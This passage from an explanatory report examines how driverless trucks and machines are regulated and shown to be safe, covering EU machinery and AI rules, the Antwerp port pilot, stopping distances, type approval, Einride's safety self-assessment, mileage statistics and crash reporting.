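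Lawmakers argued that the two laws might overlap and that the machinery sector needed a simpler framework of its own. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, the practical benefit is that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. Ståhl and Romani report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026) that parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance to help European firms compete.

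Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposes the change. They argue that the AI Act already let companies avoid duplicate work, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. The first point is fair, because the act allows companies to build AI checks into existing risk and quality systems. But they overstate the immediate loss. The act's duties for AI in products had not yet begun to apply, and lawmakers postponed them to August 2028 for other products too, such as lifts. If the Commission acts on time, the AI rules for machinery will apply no later than those for lifts.

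The Commission may well be late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's technical standards. By the time of that update, they had published one, on quality management. Machine makers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a quality-management standard doesn't establish how reliably a tractor must detect a person.

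Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a worker and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record their safety decisions and that the data be kept for a year. But the records serve only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that asks for them, so this rule gives the driver and the safety representative no right to them.

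The list of safeguards to transfer also omits the AI Act's duties for employers, which include telling workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. The loss is limited because general EU workplace law already requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but the AI Act's duty was more specific.

The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The 2026 changes exclude AI that serves only efficiency or convenience, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. Software that plans routes to save time should therefore count if an error could send a tractor into a lane where someone is working.

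### Britain and the United States

British workplace law has no equivalent definition of a supervisor. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and others so far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, a remote-controlled vehicle that poses a risk must stop automatically when it leaves its control range. That rule plainly covers a truck driven from a control room, but it is less clear whether it covers one that drives itself. Britain's 2008 regulations on the supply of machinery follow the EU's older directive, so the new supervisor rules don't bind a maker that sells only in Great Britain. The draft code by Guy and colleagues fills some of the gap with advice. Some EU product rules still apply in Northern Ireland, and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of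 Impact* (2026) covers the 2026 AI change there.

The United States has no general counterpart to the CE declaration for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforces the Act, while a separate agency regulates mines. OSHA's rules for forklifts and similar trucks assume a trained operator and don't cover vehicles built mainly for earthmoving or road haulage. Makers of AGVs can follow a voluntary standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, which may also help show that the industry recognises a hazard. States can set stricter rules. California required an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power, and in 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to change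 the rule.

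## Trucks that leave the gate: closed sites and public roads compared

Workplace and machinery law can cover a driverless truck as long as it stays on private land. In September 2026 the Port of Antwerp-Bruges announced a pilot with an autonomous truck that will leave private land on every trip. Inceptio Technology, a Chinese developer of self-driving truck systems, and the logistics company Group-GTS planned to start the pilot that autumn. The truck is to carry containers day and night between Group-GTS's depot in Kallo, on the left bank of the river Scheldt, and several container terminals on the right bank, according to Transport Online's *Autonome vrachtwagen gaat dag en nacht containers vervoeren in Antwerpse haven* (2026).

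### Between Kallo and the terminals

The depot and the terminals are closed sites, but a truck can cross the river between them only by public road. The crossing nearest to Kallo is the Liefkenshoek Tunnel, which is part of a motorway around the port. Beyond the motorway, the truck has to use port roads open to everyone, including people cycling to work.

The port calls the truck autonomous, which could mean with or without a driver aboard. At Level 2 of road automation, the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver must take over when the system signals, and at Level 4 the system needs no driver within its stated conditions. According to EVmagz, Inceptio's more than 4,000 trucks in China operate at Level 3 or just below it, so each has a driver. Its chief executive, Julian Ma, describes Level 4 as "an accelerating evolution". The first trips in Antwerp will therefore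 probably have a person in the cab.

Belgium has allowed tests without a driver in the vehicle since 1 May 2018, according to Crowell & Moring's *Belgium Allows Fully Autonomous Vehicles To Be Tested on the Public Highway* (2018). Article 59/1 of the Highway Code lets the federal mobility minister exempt pilot projects from some of the code's rules. If an attentive driver sits in the Inceptio truck, it may need few exemptions or none. A later phase with an empty cab would have to use Article 59/1, because Belgian law did not allow commercial roll-out when the Flemish government published the Department of Mobility and Public Works' *Roadmap for the commercial roll-out of autonomous transport*. The Antwerp pilot may be commercial in that customers pay for the transport, but legally it is still a trial.

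The roadmap set a target of 30 June 2026 for a revised Highway Code and 31 July for the first licences for robotaxis and driverless shuttles, dates the department called ambitious. Two driverless vans began a year-long trial in Brussels on 30 November 2026. At the time, the region's mobility minister, Elke Van den Brandt, still described a "sound framework for autonomous vehicles" as a next step, according to *Brussels becomes testing ground for self-driving delivery and rubbish vans* (The Brussels Times, 2026). This suggests the timetable has slipped, at least in Brussels.

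On 16 September 2025 the Swedish company Einride demonstrated a driverless, cabless truck on a public road in the port. A remote operator supervised it from a control centre, where one person can oversee several trucks, according to Motor Transport. This was a single demonstration with the authorities' agreement, a much smaller undertaking than running a service every night.

### What changes at the gate

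Shakeri writes each condition of an ODD as a statement that is true or false at a given time and place. The operator of a closed site can make many of these statements true, for example with a fence or a speed limit. On a public road, the truck has to check them itself, which engineers call ODD monitoring. If fog closes in or a person appears on the motorway, the truck has to detect that it has left its ODD and end the trip safely.

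A motorway is the public road most like a closed site. Traffic in the two directions is separate, vehicles enter only at junctions, and the law keeps pedestrians and cyclists out. But drivers get out of broken-down cars, and road workers step over the barrier. The port roads at either end are harder for driverless trucks because cyclists and visiting drivers share them. Hutchison Ports set out to train people at Laem Chabang to expect driverless trucks, but nobody can train everyone who uses these roads.

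Leaving the site can raise a vehicle's hazard rating. In the earlier example, a van at 25 mph in an open yard scored S3, E3 and C3, which gave ASIL C. On a busy road, a truck meets other people on every trip, so exposure rises to E4 and the rating to ASIL D, the highest. A driver in the cab could lower the controllability score to C2 and the rating to ASIL C, provided the driver is still paying attention after hours of watching the truck steer itself.

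The operator also loses the power to stop other traffic. When a vehicle breaks down at Maasvlakte II, the control system can close that part of the yard to every AGV. On a motorway, the truck's supervisor has to call the road authority or the police, because only they can close the lane. If that lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, another one arrives every 3.6 seconds on average until the lane is closed.

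Speed makes a bigger difference than any of these. The table compares three driverless vehicles on closed sites with a truck at 90 km/h, the Belgian motorway limit for heavy lorries. Its figures are again based on a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s² on a level, dry surface.

| Vehicle and place | Top speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo tractor on trial at Brussels Airport | 12 km/h | 3.5 m |
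| Container shuttle at the Medrepair terminal, Antwerp | 15 km/h | 5 m |
| Container trucks at Laem Chabang | 30 km/h | 15.7 m |
| Lorry on a Belgian motorway | 90 km/h | 117 m |

The airport tractor also keeps to four fixed routes, according to BRF's *Brüsseler Flughafen testet autonomes Zugfahrzeug* (2026). The Medrepair shuttle can weigh 63 tonnes fully loaded, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Antwerp-Bruges new autonomous electric shuttle at Medrepair*, whereas an ordinary Belgian lorry is limited to 44 tonnes. At 90 km/h, though, the lorry has about 25 times the shuttle's kinetic energy. If a wet road cut the lorry's deceleration to 2.1 m/s², the rate at which the haul truck in British Columbia slowed as it slid, it would need about 160 metres to stop.

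In July 2026 the Belgian company Aidoptation received the EU's first permit to test a Level 4 car on motorways at 120 km/h (Popa, 2026, *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*). A car brakes harder than a loaded lorry, but at 7 m/s² it would still need 96 metres to stop from that speed.

### When stopping is the hazard

On a closed site, a vehicle that detects a fault can usually stop where it is, although the mine incidents showed that there may be danger when it starts again. On a motorway, the danger begins as soon as the truck slows down. A driver approaching at 90 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop, so the driver must recognise from at least that distance that the truck is stationary. This is difficult because a stationary truck looks much like a moving one from behind.

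Road engineers therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, the least dangerous state the truck can reach from its current position. This might mean stopping on a hard shoulder, in a lay-by or, if the truck can get no further, in its own lane with the hazard lights on. To get there, the truck needs working steering, brakes and sensors even after something has failed. For example, if it has to drive 1 kilometre to a lay-by at 50 km/h, its remaining systems must keep it in its lane for 72 seconds.

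A vehicle that can do this is fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, while a fail-safe vehicle only has to stop safely. This is expensive because the truck needs backup steering, braking, power and computing. In a tunnel without a hard shoulder, even a fail-operational truck has nowhere to pull over and must drive on to the exit.

A terminal can build its own radio network and test the coverage in every lane, but a truck on a public road depends on public mobile networks, and its supervisor may lose contact with it when it most needs help. The truck must therefore be able to reach a minimal risk condition without an order from anyone.

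### From machinery rules to type approval

Most makers of driverless machines for closed sites in the EU may assess their own products under the Machinery Regulation. But a truck for public roads needs type approval, in which a national authority checks the design and issues a certificate before the maker sells the vehicle. *Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities approve automated driving systems in driverless vehicles. It covers only predefined areas or routes and parking facilities, so approval doesn't allow a truck to drive itself on every public road.

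Type approval doesn't give permission to drive. An amendment to the Convention on Road Traffic, in force since 14 July 2022, lets countries admit driverless vehicles outside trials if the vehicles meet technical regulations and national law governs their operation. Permission under national law applies only within that country, so a truck approved for a route in Antwerp would need a second set of permissions to continue to Rotterdam. By 29 September 2026, 22 countries had joined a European initiative to set up large cross-border test areas, according to Transport Online's *Nederland en 21 andere landen bereiden grensoverschrijdende inzet autonome voertuigen voor* (2026).

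Even road tests need separate permission. The van maker Zelos obtained a Belgian test plate in September 2026 but still needs the transport authorities' authorisation to test on real roads (Monika, 2026, *Zelos obtains Belgian Y Test Plate for RoboVan road testing*). Germany has gone further, and since 2021 its road traffic act has allowed driverless vehicles in operating areas that an authority has approved, provided a human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. This role resembles the supervisor in EU machinery law. In September 2026 an Einride truck delivering goods to a Lidl supermarket became the first cabless truck on German public roads, according to *Lidl and Einride put Germany’s first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026).

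On a single trip from Kallo, a truck moves between legal regimes without any change to its hardware or software. At the depot, Group-GTS has to protect its workers and visitors. On the motorway, the Highway Code and any exemption from it apply. Inside the terminal gate, another operator's traffic rules apply, and that operator may have assumed slow vehicles or trained drivers in its safety argument. Somebody has to check that the truck switches to the right limits at each gate. A truck that still used its motorway settings in a terminal could drive at three times the local speed limit.

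### Einride's voluntary assessment

The United States has no equivalent to European type approval. Truck makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority has to approve the automated driving system before use. The road safety agency NHTSA invites companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. On 25 March 2026, Einride (2026) announced that it was the first operator of cabless Level 4 trucks to publish one.

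The assessment summarises a safety case for a truck that has never had a seat for a driver. Its main parts are:

- **Driving and checking.** Software that engineers have trained by machine learning drives the truck, and an independent "safety checker" with fixed rules monitors it. Fixed rules make the checker easier to test exhaustively than the software it supervises, much like the small separate controller suggested earlier for closing zones in a terminal.
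- **Redundancy.** The truck has duplicate systems for steering, braking, power, sensing and computing, so that it can keep driving after a fault.
- **Fallback.** When the truck reaches a limit of its own systems or of its surroundings, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.
- **Testing.** Einride tests in simulation, then with real hardware and vehicles connected to simulators, then on a proving ground, and finally at the site where the truck will work.
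- **Management.** A safety team that is independent of operations oversees the system, and Einride can ground the whole fleet.

If a fault in shared software causes one crash, every truck running that software may have the same fault, so the operator may need to ground the whole fleet. Auckland's port stopped all 27 straddle carriers for this reason after one of them hit a container. A road operator has to stop trucks that are spread over several cities, and each truck needs somewhere safe to park.

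Einride's announcement lists methods and standards but gives no distances driven, collisions or failure rates. NHTSA does not check the content, and its index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, carries a notice that listing a company is not an endorsement or approval. The 26 companies listed include Apple, which cancelled its car project in 2024.

Outside audits provide an independent check that a self-assessment can't. Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* reports that the Swedish research institute RISE reviewed the safety case and found the safety satisfactory for the intended design and operating conditions. CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes* (2026) reports that Einride has also engaged the certification company TÜV SÜD to review its safety management. Nourie Boraie of Einride told RISE that audits make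 the company's claims "verifiable, not visionary", but people other than the auditor can verify the claims only if they can read the audit and the evidence behind it.

### Arguing from miles

Developers of road vehicles increasingly support their safety cases with the distance they have driven. They rely on the 3/*n* rule that earlier sections applied to gate entries and test runs. If a certain kind of crash happens at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). When λ is 3/*n*, that probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so a company that has driven *n* miles without such a crash can rule out any rate above 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

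Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would have taken a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone.

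Driverless cars are now closer to the mileage RAND calculated. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, that distance would only rule out rates above about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that RAND used. Waymo therefore also compares more frequent events, and reports about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities.

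Frequent events are easier to measure because precision depends on how many events a fleet has recorded. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs about 96 events, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2. RAND calculated that recording this many deaths at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so a fleet would record 96 of them much sooner. The comparison still depends on how the company estimates the number of crashes human drivers would have had, since people fail to report many minor crashes.

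EVmagz reports that Inceptio's trucks in China have covered more than 400 million kilometres (about 250 million miles), which is close to RAND's target. But drivers were aboard to correct mistakes, so a good record over that distance would put an upper limit on the crash rate of the truck and driver together. It would be weak evidence about a truck with no driver in Antwerp unless Inceptio also published how often drivers had to intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

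### Why a site can't drive its way to proof

A fleet of 100 driverless trucks, the size that Felixstowe's is due to reach, would cover 2 million kilometres a year if each truck drove 20,000 kilometres. That distance per truck is an assumption, but a reasonable one for short trips at low speed. At that rate, the fleet would need about 220 years to drive RAND's 275 million miles (about 443 million kilometres), and the port would have to replace the trucks many times in that period.

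Deaths per mile are a poor measure of safety in a port, because a mile in a fenced yard puts nobody at risk, while a mile on a quay full of lashers may be riskier than one on a motorway. Hours are a somewhat better measure. At an average of 15 km/h, the fleet would drive about 133,000 hours a year, so it would need more than 22 years to reach the 3 million hours without a dangerous failure that Performance Level d implies.

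A site operator therefore has to base its safety argument mainly on limits that engineers build in and can test one by one. The operator caps the speed, which limits the stopping distance, and checks that the sensors reach further than that distance and that no stack or parked trailer blocks their view. Each step needs a modest number of tests. For example, if a fully loaded truck stops within 20 metres on wet ground 59 times in a row, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such stops will be that short, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. A test crew could run those 59 stops in a day or two.

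This argument has two weaknesses. The tests cover only the conditions in which the crew ran them, and every step of the argument must hold at the same time. Good brakes and good sensors did not stop a truck from colliding with the water cart at Jimblebar, because the truck's route went through an unmarked junction. Driving on public roads has an advantage here because it can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test. A site operator can reduce the number of such hazards by controlling who enters and where vehicles go, but can't be sure of having removed them all.

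Sites can also count more frequent events, such as hard braking. If each of the 100 trucks brakes hard for a person once a week, the port will record about 100 events a week, enough to tell whether a new road layout has made hard braking much more or less common. The link between hard braking and injury is uncertain, though, because a truck that brakes hard more often may be meeting more people or may have become better at detecting them.

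Developers of autonomous road vehicles don't rely on miles alone either. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, an American company that automates long-distance trucks, has sections on the truck's ODD, response to faults, redundancy and minimal risk condition as well as on performance indicators. The two settings differ after launch, when the operator of a large road fleet can eventually test its engineering argument against a statistical record, while a port's fleet may never drive far enough to allow this.

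### Who learns about a crash

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States. The agency publishes the reports in a downloadable database. The order does not cover crashes inside fenced terminals, where workplace law determines how crash information is handled.

| Place | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | What outsiders can see |
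|---|---|---|---|
| US public road | Maker or operator to NHTSA | Crashes of automated vehicles, including many without injuries | Individual reports, with some details withheld |
| US workplace | Employer to OSHA | A death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Short records of severe injuries and inspections |
| British workplace | Employer to HSE | A death, listed injuries, more than seven days off normal work, or a listed dangerous occurrence | Mostly statistics and prosecutions |

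In each of Auckland's two collisions, a driverless machine hit a container and nobody was hurt. Similar collisions on an American road could well have gone into NHTSA's database, but in an American terminal the employer would not have had to report either one to OSHA. The public would probably have learned of them only if a worker or the port had disclosed them.

The federal database also has gaps. It does not include the miles each fleet drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate without figures from the companies. Companies can withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, and a car with many sensors will record minor bumps that a car with fewer would miss. Still, a researcher can look up whether a robotaxi has hit a cyclist in a given city, while no comparable source exists for the trucks at Felixstowe.

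### A record that only the operator sees

The obvious objection to the engineering argument is that a site can hide the evidence that would refute it. An operator knows how often its trucks brake hard, leave their lanes or start to move with someone nearby, and it may keep this information private. It has reasons to do so, since customers might take a long list of near misses as a sign of danger when it shows only that the operator is looking for them, and workers may report fewer of their own mistakes if the press can read the reports.

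Neither reason justifies publishing nothing. Ports could release summaries of incidents through a regulator, as mines in Western Australia do, or through a trade association. They could publish the distance driven alongside these summaries. A voluntary assessment like Einride's would be a start, but the company writing it decides which numbers to leave out.

Secrecy also puts workers at other ports at risk. If a fleet operator in one country discovers that its trucks don't recognise a kneeling worker, another port with the same trucks may find out only when someone there is hurt. When a truck crashes on a public road, an investigator or a rival company can at least read about it.

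### One gate's argument at the next gate

A safety case for one site also proves little about another, partly because the trucks may differ. Shakeri points out that an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever engineers alter that system's sensors or design. Two ports that buy the same model a year apart may therefore have trucks with different ODDs, even if their yards are alike.

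Another port can reuse evidence about the truck itself, such as brake tests, sensor ranges and failure rates, if it has the same version and similar conditions. It has to gather its own evidence about fences, routes, training and supervisors, because these are specific to the site. If a safety case separates the two kinds of evidence and lists what the vehicle part assumes about the site, an operator could check those assumptions at each new site without starting again.

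Developers already work partly in this way. Einride does its last stage of testing at each site before deployment. The *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* from the European freight project AWARD evaluates safety goals such as collision avoidance separately for each use case. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.) Such checks take time and money at every site, so a supplier that wants to sell the same truck to 50 ports has an interest in keeping them short.

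Evidence from public roads transfers to new places better than evidence from closed sites, but not to all conditions. A robotaxi that drives safely in Phoenix has encountered thousands of unfamiliar people and vehicles, which helps prepare it for Los Angeles but not for snow in Oslo. The EU's rules reflect this limit by tying a driverless vehicle's approval to a predefined area or route. In *Self-driving trucks and logistics* (2025), from the Dutch institute TNO, Van Meijeren expected a similar path for trucks, arguing that only enclosed areas such as the APM terminal on the Maasvlakte were then suitable and that certain corridors might follow.

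The Antwerp route is such a corridor and will test both kinds of argument. The pilot's partners can drive the motorway section hundreds of times and compare the truck with human drivers there. Counting trips will help less at the gates, because each terminal on the right bank has its own lanes, cranes and rules. Even if the truck works well at the first terminal, the partners will still have to show the second terminal that the truck stops where the crane operators and lashers there expect it to.
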